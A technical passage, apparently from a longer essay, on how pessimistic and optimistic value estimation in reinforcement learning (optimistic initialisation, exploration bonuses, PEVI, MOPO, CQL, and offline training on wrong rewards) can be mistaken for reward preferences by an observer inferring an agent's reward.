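The best degree of pessimism varies between tasks. In Özalp's experiments, raising β from 0 to 0.5 roughly tripled the score on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but lowered the score on a moon-landing task from 266 to −78. Several methods therefore adjust the pessimism during training. Özalp describes two of them. One, by Moskovitz and colleagues, tries different levels and favours those that work. The other, by Cetin and Celiktutan, adjusts the level to bring the average bias to zero. Even with no average bias, the remaining errors can favour some options over others.

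More recent methods change the bias from one update to the next. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, use two actors that each propose a next action. In one version, the agent takes the lower of two critics' values for each proposal and averages the results, giving a fixed weight to the proposal with the smaller prediction error. Another version replaces one of these values with a single critic's uncorrected estimate, which reintroduces some overestimation. Like Lan and colleagues, they found that overestimation helps in some tasks and underestimation in others.

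Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a random penalty that is larger on average where the critic predicts a wider spread of returns. They warn that too much pessimism can make an agent prefer a familiar action to a better one it hasn't tried, but their numerical example doesn't show this. The familiar action is worth 1 and the untried one 2. After estimation errors and penalties, the agent values them at 1 and 1.6, so it still prefers the better one. The penalty on the untried action is 0.5 and would have to exceed 1.1 to reverse the choice.

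In Zou and colleagues' method, the agent ranks several possible next actions by the average of two critics' estimates minus a multiple of their disagreement, and a third critic checks the value of the action the agent selects. This correction has less weight when the evidence is weak, and it stops after a set period of training. The underlying algorithm's bias remains after that, so a TD3 agent goes back to using the lower of two critics' estimates.

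An observer who fits one fixed reward to the whole learning history of such an agent gets a blend of its earlier and later tendencies, which may not predict its choices in either period. After 25 tries of the gamble in the first row of the table, the agent that uses the lower of two critics values it at −0.01. If the algorithm then drops the penalty, the value rises to 0.10 and the agent starts to gamble without any new data. The observer can't tell whether the agent learned more or its algorithm became less pessimistic, but either way the change came from the value updates.

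That conclusion depends on the reward staying the same during training, but the reward changes if the algorithm adjusts an entropy bonus as it learns.

It also matters which of the agent's policies the observer sees. Nauman and Cygan train one actor to seek out actions on which the critics disagree and use it only for exploration. A second, pessimistic actor supplies the actions for value updates and for testing. An observer would see the agent favor unfamiliar actions during training and avoid them in tests, although both actors learn from the same reward.

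## Optimistic starting values and exploration bonuses

An agent may also favour untried actions because its value estimates started too high. Suppose a greedy agent chooses between two buttons, one that always gives a reward of 0.1 and one that always gives a reward of 1. If both estimates start at 0, the agent presses a button at random. That button's estimate rises above 0, so the agent keeps pressing it. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* to show that a greedy agent can get stuck with the worse option forever.

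Now let both estimates start at 2, with a learning rate of 0.5. If the agent presses the poor button first, that button's estimate drops to 1.05, and the agent switches to the good button, still at 2. After five presses of the good button, its estimate has fallen to 1.03, so the agent tries the poor one again. This lowers the poor button's estimate to 0.58, and the agent presses the good button from then on.

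In optimistic initialisation, the agent's starting estimates are higher than any payment it receives, so it tries every action without ever choosing at random. This prevents it from giving up on a good action it has hardly sampled. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that when an agent has to find a goal and its starting values are too low, the time to reach the goal once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values in an environment without randomness, it grows only polynomially.

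Optimistic starting values make an agent spend time on bad options. *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021) warns that high starting values may lengthen training significantly. In *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014) compared an optimistic agent with an ordinary one in Atari games. The optimistic agent learned faster in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. In Private Eye, where enemies take away points, it took much longer to learn that some states were bad. An observer could easily mistake this slow learning for a reward that gives little weight to losses.

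### Wiewiora's proof

Wiewiora showed that a learner with high starting values has an exact double whose starting values are ordinary but whose reward is different. The proof uses a potential Φ(s), which is any fixed number assigned to each state. The matching shaping reward for a step from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This has the same form as the reward change that left a fixed policy's choices unchanged, with the sign reversed.

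The shaped learner starts with a table Q₀ and receives r + F at each step. The optimistic starter begins with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only r. Write Q for the shaped learner's table and Q′ for the optimistic starter's. The claim is that if both go through the same experiences with the same learning rate, then at all times

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

This is true at the start. Suppose it is still true after some number of steps, and both learners then take action a in state s, receive the payment r and arrive in s′. The shaped learner's prediction error is

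δ = r + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The optimistic starter's prediction error is

δ′ = r + γ · max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it doesn't affect which action has the highest value, and we can move it outside the maximum. That turns δ′ into δ. Both learners therefore change the same cell by the same amount, α · δ, and their tables still differ by Φ(s). By induction, this holds after any number of steps.

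Wiewiora's second theorem states that both learners have the same probabilities for the next action if their choice rule depends only on the differences between values in a state, as greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax rules do. This is because the two tables differ in each state by an amount that is the same for all actions. The environment also responds to both learners in the same way, so any given learning history is as likely for one as for the other.

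Wiewiora adds that the results extend to other methods that learn from prediction errors. They also hold under most of the distortions in the earlier sections. If the two prediction errors are equal, they stay equal when a rule scales positive and negative errors differently. They also stay equal when the lower of two critics' values is used, as long as both critics start higher by Φ(s).

### A reward of −1 per step

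If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and we raise every starting value by 10, the potential is 10 everywhere and the matching shaping reward is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 per step. In general, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward corresponds to a constant potential of c/(γ − 1).

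Nothing follows the last step of an episode, so the final state has a value of 0 for both learners and its potential must also be 0. The shaping reward for that step is therefore 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10.

For example, an agent passes through two rooms, and in each it can wait or move on. Moving on from the second room ends the episode with a reward of 1, and no other action is rewarded. The table shows two greedy learners with a learning rate of 0.5 taking the same four steps. The last two steps belong to a second episode.

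| Step | Reward, plain | Reward, shaped | Prediction error of both | New estimate, started at 10 | New estimate, started at 0 with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, move on | 0 | −1 | −1 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Room 2, move on | 1 | −9 | −9 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| Room 1, wait | 0 | −1 | −1 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| Room 1, move on | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 9.25 | −0.75 |

The estimates are always 10 apart. At the third step both learners wait, because waiting is the action they haven't tried in that room.

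With the proper final term, the shaping rewards add up to −10 after discounting, however long the episode lasts. Over three steps, the discounted rewards are −1, −0.9 and −8.1. Leaving out the final term changes the task. For example, an agent might be able to either quit immediately for a reward of 0 or take ten steps to a prize of 5, which is worth 1.94 after discounting. If the shaping reward is −1 on every step, including the last, going for the prize is worth −4.58 and quitting is worth −1, so the agent quits. If the shaping reward on the last step is −10 instead, going for the prize is worth −8.06 and quitting is worth −10, so the agent goes for the prize.

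Machado and colleagues addressed this with a final penalty that stands in for the steps an agent skips by finishing early. Müller and Kudenko had a related problem in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and episodes stopped after 250 steps. To offset this penalty, they used a large negative potential, which turned the final term into a large bonus for ending an episode anywhere. Some agents kept returning to a spot where an earlier episode had timed out.

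In another version of the grid, only the goal gave a reward and the discount factor was 0.95. Müller and Kudenko gave the agents starting values of −1, 0 or 1, a potential based on the distance to the goal, and various constant shifts in reward. The agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting value, for example 0.05 per step for a starting value of 1. The matching shift cancelled the effect of the starting values, as Wiewiora's result implies.

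### What more observation cannot show

Wiewiora's proof holds for every sequence of experience, so even an observer with the complete learning history can't tell the two learners apart. Both learners also respond in the same way if the observer changes the transition probabilities, the rewards or the paths between states. This is because the shaping reward depends only on the state the agent leaves and the state it reaches, whereas the equivalent reward for a fixed policy depends on the transition probabilities.

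Confusing the two learners does limited harm. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged and that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may change them. An observer who picks the wrong learner will still predict behaviour correctly once learning has finished, provided the inferred reward includes the final term.

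The shaped learner is optimistic too, which is a further reason not to worry. Its shaping rewards lower the correct value of every action by 10, so its starting value of 0 is as far above the correct value as the other learner's 10. The two learners' estimates are wrong by the same amount at every later step. An agent with the shaped reward and accurate value estimates wouldn't explore at all, and in the two rooms it would head straight for the exit. The observer can't tell whether the designer raised the starting values or lowered the rewards, but in both cases the exploration comes from value estimates that are too high.

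Whether a starting value of 0 is neutral therefore depends on the rewards. Rashid and colleagues note that when rewards are never negative, a new network's usual near-zero outputs are the lowest values possible, which makes the agent pessimistic.

### Where the equivalence fails

The proof assumes a potential that is the same for all actions in a state. No such potential can reproduce the case where the gamble button starts at 10 and the sure button starts at its correct value. An observer of the learning history could tell this optimistic start from a fixed reward bonus for gambling. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gamble's excess value shrinks to about 1 after 22 tries and 0.1 after 44, whereas the bonus would keep its full effect. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended shaping to potentials that depend on the action.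 But Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that such advice remains sound only if it changes how the agent chooses as well as its reward.

A choice rule that depends on the absolute size of the values, not just the differences between them, also breaks the match. For example, an agent that picks actions in proportion to their estimated values chooses the better action 75% of the time when the estimates are 1 and 3, but only 54% of the time when they are 11 and 13. Wiewiora remarks that almost all rules in use depend only on differences, so this exception rarely helps an observer.

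Potentials that change during training are another exception. Müller and Kudenko cite a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that such potentials leave the optimal policies unchanged, although no choice of starting values can reproduce the learning process.

An auditor who can retrain the agent has better options. Setting all starting values to 0 turns the optimistic starter into an ordinary learner, while the shaped learner explores as before. Restarting the original code doesn't help, because it restores the high starting values. Changing the discount factor can also work. Suppose the code hard-codes −1 per step and −10 at the end, and the auditor lowers the discount factor to 0.5. For the shaped learner, waiting forever is now worth −2 and finishing is worth the prize minus 10, so it finishes only for a prize above 8. The optimistic starter, once its estimates have settled, finishes for any prize.

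### Starting values in deep networks

When an agent stores its value estimates in a table, an optimistic starting estimate for an action stays high until the agent tries that action. In a neural network, the estimate can fall sooner, because updates for one state change the outputs for others. Rashid and colleagues demonstrated this with ten small networks whose outputs all started near 3. After training on a few data points, the networks gave very different values away from those points, and many of their outputs there were no longer high. A deep agent that starts out optimistic about every action can therefore stop exploring long before it has tried them all.

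A network that loses its initial optimism can still be equivalent to one trained with shaping rewards. Most value networks add a trainable offset to each output. Raising these offsets by 10 raises every value by 10 and leaves the gradients unchanged, so Wiewiora's argument still applies to a constant potential. The values of the two networks stay 10 apart, and generalisation reduces their optimism in the same way. This assumes that the training method doesn't shrink large weights and that the final shaping term is correct.

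Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, also argue that constant reward shifts act like different starting values in deep networks. They found that subtracting a constant from every reward improved exploration. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses such a shift in a deep agent that tunes a genetic algorithm. Müller and Kudenko point out that Sun and colleagues left out the final term, so their shift can change which policy is best in tasks where episodes end.

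Rashid and colleagues had less success. They tested both methods on a chain of 100 states, where moving left gave a small reward and reaching the far right gave a larger one. Raising the final offsets to 1 helped a DQN considerably, but every agent trained with a constant subtracted from its rewards settled on the small reward. The missing final term may explain part of the gap, since they describe subtracting the same constant from all rewards. In a maze that the agent saw as an image, neither method made much difference.

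The equivalence is less reliable when the potential varies between states. A network may lose its state-specific starting values after a few updates on other states, whereas the shaping reward is added at every step. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against assuming that Wiewiora's result holds for nonlinear networks without further conditions.

### Bonuses that depend on visit counts

Designers can also encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bonus that shrinks as the number of visits to a state grows. A common choice is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits and β sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is then β/2 on the fourth visit to a state and β/10 on the hundredth. When states are screen images that never repeat exactly, researchers estimate how familiar a state is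 instead of counting visits.

No fixed reward on states and actions can express a count-based exploration bonus, because the bonus for a state shrinks with each visit. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, add the visit counts to the state, so that a fixed reward on the enlarged state can express the bonus exactly. Agents trained this way explored better in the paper's experiments.

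Reward can explain an attraction that fades with familiarity, but only if the reward depends on the agent's own history. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the current state and payment can rule out this explanation and attribute the fading to value estimates. An observer without that knowledge cannot tell from the fading alone which explanation is right.

The first visit is more informative. In the two-button example, suppose both estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the nth press of a button earns a bonus of 1/√n. If the agent presses the poor button first, its estimate rises to 0.55. The bonus then shrinks, but the estimate never falls to 0, so the greedy agent never tries the good button. Rashid's and Sun's groups both stress this weakness, which arises because a bonus can't attract the agent until the agent has experienced it. An accurate agent with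 the same reward would know about the bonus beforehand and try both buttons.

Rashid and colleagues' own algorithm, OPIQ, adds the optimism to the values instead. When the agent chooses, it ranks actions by

Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

where N(s, a) counts how often it has taken action a in state s, and C and M set the size of the bonus and how fast it shrinks. With C and M both equal to 1 and no bonus in the reward, one press of the poor button gives it a score of 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The untried button scores 1, so the agent presses it next. OPIQ also uses these raised values in its update targets, which draws the agent back to states where it hasn't yet tried everything.

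The maze experiment compared two DQNs that received the same count-based bonus in their reward. One of them also added a count-based term to its values, but only when choosing actions, and only that agent found the goal. Rashid and colleagues ran each version eight times and report that the two differed only in how they chose actions. Adding optimism to the values as well as the reward can therefore visibly change what a deep agent does.

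This refines the earlier check for maximisation bias. If the agent prefers actions it has never tried, that suggests high starting values or a bonus in the choice rule. The lack of this preference doesn't rule out a bonus in the reward, because a learner whose values start at 0 may respond to that bonus only after trying the action.

If the learning rate is constant, optimistic starting values and exploration bonuses fade at different speeds, which gives the observer another clue. In a single-step task with a learning rate of 0.1, a starting excess of 10 shrinks to 0.05 after 50 tries of an action, while a bonus of 10/√n is still 1.4. The starting excess lasts longer in tasks with more steps, because the values of later states also start too high, so the observer would have to compare whole learning curves.

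Exploration bonuses can also leave an agent with a worse policy at the end of training. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to do this if the agent learns its task fully. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert bonuses into a potential-based form. The agent receives its bonuses during an episode, and their discounted total is subtracted at the last step. In two small grid tasks, this kept the agent from settling on a worse policy. Bahrpeyma adds that the guarantee holds only if the shaping reward at each step doesn't depend on later actions.

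## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline pessimism lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the fixed dataset from which an agent learns, such as health records or recordings of human drivers. The trained agent may then seem to prefer familiar things, whatever its reward. An exploration bonus has the opposite effect, drawing an agent towards whatever it knows little about.

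### Errors that the agent never gets to correct

An agent that learns by acting corrects many of its overestimates, because it tries the overvalued actions and gets lower rewards than it expected. An offline agent can't do this. Suppose a dataset contains 100 tries of a familiar action with a mean reward of 0.5 and one try each of ten rare actions, whose rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten rare-action rewards is 1.54 on average. A learner that compares average rewards in the dataset picks a rare action about 97% of the time, and it receives no further rewards that could correct the mistake.

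Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this problem spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* They distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty, which arises when the dataset may not contain the best course of action. An algorithm can't supply the missing information, but it can avoid overvaluing actions that did well by chance.

A deep network adds its own errors. It outputs a value for every action, including actions that never appear in the dataset for that state, and the data cannot correct its values for those missing actions. Maximisation bias then favours the values that are too high.

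### A penalty that shrinks with the count

Jin's group proposed pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI. In its simplest form, for a table of values, the algorithm starts at the last step of the task and works backwards:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + V(s′)] − β/√n(s, a)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the dataset contains action a in state s at that step, the average is taken over those records, and V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state. An action missing from the dataset gets the lowest value the designer allows. With β = 3, the average value is 0.2 for the familiar action in the example and −1.46 for the luckiest rare one, so the agent picks a rare action less than 1% of the time.

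Jin and colleagues point out that this penalty is an exploration bonus with its sign reversed. They prove that the agent's shortfall depends only on how well the dataset covers the best course of action.

Apart from sampling errors and the limits on the values, an accurate agent would make the same choices if its reward were

r(s, a) − β/√n(s, a)

This is the bias term b(s, a) from the earlier discussion of fixed policies. The counts in a fixed dataset never change, unlike the counts behind an exploration bonus, so the term matches a changed reward exactly throughout training.

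The size of the penalty also depends on the length of the task. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) analyses a tabular version in which the penalty is of order H/√n, where H is the number of steps. If a designer follows that rule, doubling the length of the task doubles the agent's apparent dislike of rare actions, which would be unusual for a preference.

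### A penalty subtracted from the reward

Model-based methods first learn to predict the environment and then train the agent on imagined experience. *MOPO* (2020) trains a model of the environment on the dataset and lowers every imagined reward by an uncertainty penalty:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) measures how unreliable the model is for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, u would be the distance between the predicted and the real transition probabilities. The agent doesn't know the real ones, so designers use an upper bound on that distance, as *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. *MOPO* proves that the resulting policy can perform about as well as any policy that keeps to states and actions with low uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline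 Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the same kind of penalty to real robots.

MOPO's caution is better described as pessimism than as reward weighting, because the uncertainty penalty stands in for errors in the model and the agent never incurs it in the real environment. Measured against the reward in the dataset, the agent's values are too low. The caution could also be called reward weighting, since the equivalent reward is r̃ itself and an entropy bonus counted as reward above because training maximises it. But the reward would then change with every new dataset.

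How the penalty changes with more data depends on the choice of u. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes u as the disagreement among several models, which should shrink as data accumulate. But according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original MOPO experiments used only an estimate of outcome noise, taking the largest value that any of the models predicted. Like Özalp's penalty for outcome noise, this penalty persists for random outcomes even when data are plentiful. An observer therefore can't assume that more data will remove the agent's caution just because the designer calls u uncertainty.

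### A penalty on departing from the data

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, doesn't need a count or a model of the environment. While the agent fits its values to the dataset, training also pushes down the values of actions that the current policy takes and pushes up the values of actions in the data. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a, and D(a|s) for that action's share of the dataset in state s. In one version, training minimises this loss in each state:

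α · Σ [π(a|s) − D(a|s)] · Q(s, a) + ½ · Σ D(a|s) · [Q(s, a) − target]²

Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · [π(a|s)/D(a|s) − 1]

The penalty on an action therefore depends on how much more often the policy takes it than it appears in the data. If one of two actions makes up 10% of the data and the policy takes it half the time, its penalty is 4α, while the other action gets a bonus of 0.44α. Averaged over the policy's choices, the value falls by 1.78α. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this average is the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the policy and the data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under some conditions, the estimated value of the policy as a whole is too low, although estimates for single actions can still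 be too high.

Suppose the task has a single step, α is 0.5 and the rare action is worth 1 more than the common one. The policy settles where the two penalised values are equal, which is at 28% for the rare action. An accurate greedy agent would always take the rare action. If both rewards are zero, the policy takes the rare action 10% of the time, matching the data exactly.

| Method | Equivalent reward | What the penalty depends on | Four times as much data, same proportions |
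|---|---|---|---|
| PEVI | r − β/√n(s, a) | How often the pair appears | Penalty halves |
| MOPO | r − λ · u(s, a) | How uncertain the model is | Penalty shrinks if u measures disagreement |
| CQL | r − α · [π(a\|s)/D(a\|s) − 1] | The action's share of the data, and the policy | Penalty stays the same |

CQL's equivalent reward contains the agent's own policy, so it changes during training and becomes fixed only when the policy does.

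### Training on the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, most of them on wrong rewards. They kept the states and actions in each dataset but replaced the reward labels with zeros, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, or the negative of the true reward. They then scored the agents by the true reward.

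The team tested five algorithms: ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; CQL and IQL, which are popular in practice; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a target return. The first benchmark, D4RL, consists of recorded attempts to make simulated robots run. The table gives ATAC's scores on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Behaviour cloning copies the actions in the data without using rewards.

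| Dataset | The data's own score | Behaviour cloning | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
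| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Hopper's true reward is 1 for every step the robot stays upright, plus its speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Negating this reward penalizes standing and moving forward. Yet the ATAC agents trained on the negated reward with medium-quality data stayed upright for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the data and 808 for agents trained on the true reward. An observer would conclude that they valued staying upright.

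For hopper and walker2d, the team removed the final step of every recorded fall before training on wrong rewards, because otherwise an agent could have stayed within the data by falling over. On the random hopper data, this change alone raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, so it accounts for much of the apparent advantage of the wrong rewards. It hurt other algorithms badly. With the true reward, CQL's score on the medium walker2d data fell from 81.4 to 2.1 after the removal, so its scores of 1.2 to 14.5 with wrong rewards don't show that those rewards caused the failure.

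The team also used the true score to choose the strength of the pessimism for each dataset and label, from at most four settings. The true reward thus influenced even the agents trained on zeros. The experiment shows that some level of pessimism produces good behaviour under a wrong label, but a designer without the true reward might not find that level.

The second benchmark, Meta-World, has a robot arm manipulate objects. For each of 15 tasks, the dataset held 10 runs of a competent script and 100 runs of the same script with noise added. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of new attempts when trained with the true reward, 88% with all rewards set to zero and 92% with the negated reward, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 58%. Under the negated reward, the failed runs in the data had much higher returns than the successful ones, because they lasted longer and no step had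 a negative reward. ATAC did worse than cloning at opening a drawer, succeeding 72% of the time with the true reward and 35% with zeros, compared with 88% for cloning.

### A gridworld with a key and lava

An example from Li and colleagues shows how an agent can ignore its reward. The agent moves through a 5 × 5 grid for up to 20 steps. Reaching a key gives 1, touching lava gives −1, and every other step before the key gives −0.01. A run ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there. The dataset contains 100 identical runs that reach the key by the best route and 400 identical runs that touch the lava.

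Behaviour cloning copies the more common run and walks into the lava, for a return of −1.19. PEVI reaches the key and gets 0.92, the best possible return. It does this whether it is given the true reward, zeros, random numbers or the negated reward, which adds a point for touching lava and subtracts one for reaching the key.

This result comes from the floor, the lowest allowed value, which PEVI assigns to anything the dataset doesn't cover. The recorded lava runs stop early, so the dataset contains no action after the lava, and PEVI gives that position the floor value. The runs to the key last the full 20 steps, so the floor doesn't affect them. Under the negated reward, the lava is worth about 1 plus the floor and the key about −0.92, ignoring the count penalties. The agent therefore goes for the key once the floor is below about −2. Because the grid has no randomness, the floor is enough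 to produce this choice without the β/√n penalty.

The data for hopper and walker2d have a similar pattern, which Li's team calls length bias. Episodes end when the robot falls, so in most of these datasets the longest episodes are also the best.

### Why enough pessimism acts as a constraint

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of collecting as much labelled reward as possible using only state-action pairs in the data. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

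The proof starts from the guarantee that a pessimistic algorithm's policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, because the algorithm assigns worst-case values wherever it has no data. The guarantee holds for every reward function that agrees with the labels on the data and is at least −R elsewhere, where R grows with the degree of pessimism.

One member of this set is the labelled reward with a fine λ for each step outside the data:

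r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a)

A policy that never leaves the data receives no penalty. The learned policy must do nearly as well as that policy under the penalized reward, so it can't leave the data often if λ is large.

Suppose the agent could gain at most K in labelled reward by leaving the data, and we tolerate an average of δ discounted steps outside it. Li's team shows that setting the penalty λ to about K/δ is then enough. If K is 10 and δ is 0.1, the penalty is about 100 per step. Because the labels lie between −1 and 1, K is finite, so a large enough penalty outweighs any labelled reward available outside the data. The remaining departure from the data depends on δ and on how much the agent could gain by leaving slightly, plus an error that vanishes as the dataset grows.

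An agent that stays within the data behaves well only if the policies that stay within it are good. When they are, the agent performs well whatever the reward labels, and the team calls the data positively biased. Data from a single optimal policy are the extreme case, because the agent can stay within them only by following that policy.

The proof covers ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, including a variant of MOPO whose penalty outside the data is as large as the largest possible return. It doesn't cover CQL or IQL, which were also less reliable with wrong rewards in the experiments.

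### What an inferred reward would contain

The fined reward is an equivalent reward for the agent. When all the reward labels are zero, it is 0 inside the dataset and −λ outside, so it reflects only what the dataset covers. An observer who infers a reward from such an agent's choices may therefore mistake the dataset's coverage for a preference. In the gridworld with the negated reward, the observer would see an agent go straight to the key and infer that it likes keys, although its reward penalises them.

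This conclusion follows from the proof but seems not to have been tested, since no published study appears to have applied a reward-inference method to agents trained this way. It also concerns the agent's reward, not that of the people who produced the data. If those people were competent, the inferred reward may describe their goals quite well, and the agent may behave well for reasons that have little to do with its own reward labels.

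### When the labels matter again

Wrong reward labels did more harm on datasets that mixed many policies. These datasets contain many ways to keep a robot upright, some much faster than others, and the agent needs the reward to choose among them. This is why ATAC's score on the mixed hopper data fell from 101.5 with the true reward to 48.1 with the negated reward.

In halfcheetah, the agent can't fall and every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so staying within the data doesn't favour the better runs. Agents with wrong rewards usually did no better than behaviour cloning there, but they didn't necessarily follow their labels. An agent that fully pursued the negated reward would run backwards, whereas ATAC with the negated reward scored 41.4 on the medium data, almost the same as cloning. The data still influenced the agent, though it no longer led to good behaviour. CQL did respond to the labels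 on random halfcheetah data, scoring 30.7 with the true reward and −5.4 with its negative.

Li's team warns that offline agents may also learn gender or racial biases from a dataset, and that changing the reward labels may not easily remove them. An agent with the right reward would then still behave badly.

The evidence for the effect comes mainly from this one group. Shin, Dragan and Brown had noticed that another offline algorithm learned well from zero or random rewards on the D4RL running tasks, but they didn't fully explain it. *TROFI* (2025), a paper on inferring rewards for offline training, cites the finding, but there seems to be no independent replication from 2025 or 2026. The original experiments left out model-based algorithms such as MOPO and image-based tasks.

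### Changing the labels or the coverage

The choices of a strongly pessimistic offline agent follow data coverage more closely than outcomes. Someone who can retrain the agent can check this by relabeling the rewards while keeping the states and actions, or by keeping the reward labels while changing which actions appear in the data and how often.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 tries of the left button, which always gives a reward of 1, and 4 tries of the right button, which always gives 1.2. PEVI with β = 1 values left at 0.9 and right at 0.7, so it chooses left. An accurate greedy agent also chooses left if its reward adds 0.4 for pressing left. The table shows what these two agents and a CQL agent with α = 0.5 do after retraining. The relabelling replaces the whole reward, including the hidden 0.4.

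| Data used for retraining | PEVI | CQL | Accurate agent with a reward for going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Left | Left 95% of the time | Left |
| All labels zero | Left | Left 96% of the time | Indifferent |
| Labels negated | Left | Left 98% of the time | Right |
| 4 tries of left, 100 of right | Right | Left 2% of the time | Left |
| 25 times as much of both | Right | Left 95% of the time | Left |

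Relabelling changes only the accurate agent's choice, and swapping the counts changes only the pessimistic agents' choices. Collecting more data in the same proportions would reveal PEVI's pessimism but not CQL's, because CQL's penalty depends on those proportions. The auditor therefore has to change the balance of the data as well as the amount.

An agent that ignores its labels may be imitating the data rather than being pessimistic. The decision transformer, which has no pessimism built in, scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on the medium hopper data under all four labels. To separate pessimism from imitation, the auditor needs data in which the most common behaviour leads out of the data, as in the gridworld, where the imitator walks into the lava and the pessimist goes to the key.

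Li's experiments come close to a full relabelling test on deep agents. However, apart from the gridworld they mostly report scores and episode lengths, and two agents can get the same score with different choices. The team also proposes a measure of how positively biased a dataset is:

bias = J* / (J* − lowest score with a wrong reward)

If J*, the best achievable score, is 100, ATAC's results give a value of about 12 for the medium hopper data and 1.7 for the medium halfcheetah data. The measure doesn't show whether the agents followed their labels, so an auditor would have to compare the agents' choices directly.

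Tests that vary the data's coverage are less complete. In navigation tasks with hazards, Li's team deleted every step that incurred a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest. The agents stayed within the cost limit in about nine of 16 tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised safety method in each task. This suggests that deleting data can replace a penalty in the reward, but the team didn't report results for the same agents trained on the full data. *Reducing Conservativeness* describes another partial test, in which CQL performed worse as the share of random data in a mixture of random and expert data rose. CQL's bias towards common actions would explain this, but so would the smaller share of expert examples.

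### Why choices alone are not enough

Both interventions change the dataset before training, which someone who only observes choices can't do. Relabelling requires even more access than the retrainer described at the start had, because the auditor has to overwrite the reward labels.

An offline agent also leaves no learning history to observe, because it makes no choices in the environment until its training is over. The choices in the dataset are those of whoever collected it. Changing the rewards or odds in the environment after training doesn't change the agent's values, because it no longer learns. Unless someone records new data and retrains the agent, an observer who can see its full history of choices or change its environment knows little more than one who watches a fixed policy.

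An observer who somehow obtained the dataset could check whether the agent avoids actions that rarely appear in it. But people who collect data usually avoid bad actions, so an accurate agent with a sensible reward would avoid many of the same actions.

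## What happens when update asymmetries are fitted to recorded choices

An agent that learns while it acts leaves a learning history, and psychologists have long used such records to infer the learning rule. They compare how well several candidate rules predict a person's choices and keep the one that predicts best. To do this, they need to know the outcome of each choice as well as the choice itself, and they usually assume a reward scale, such as one unit of reward for each cent.

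### Scoring rival learning rules

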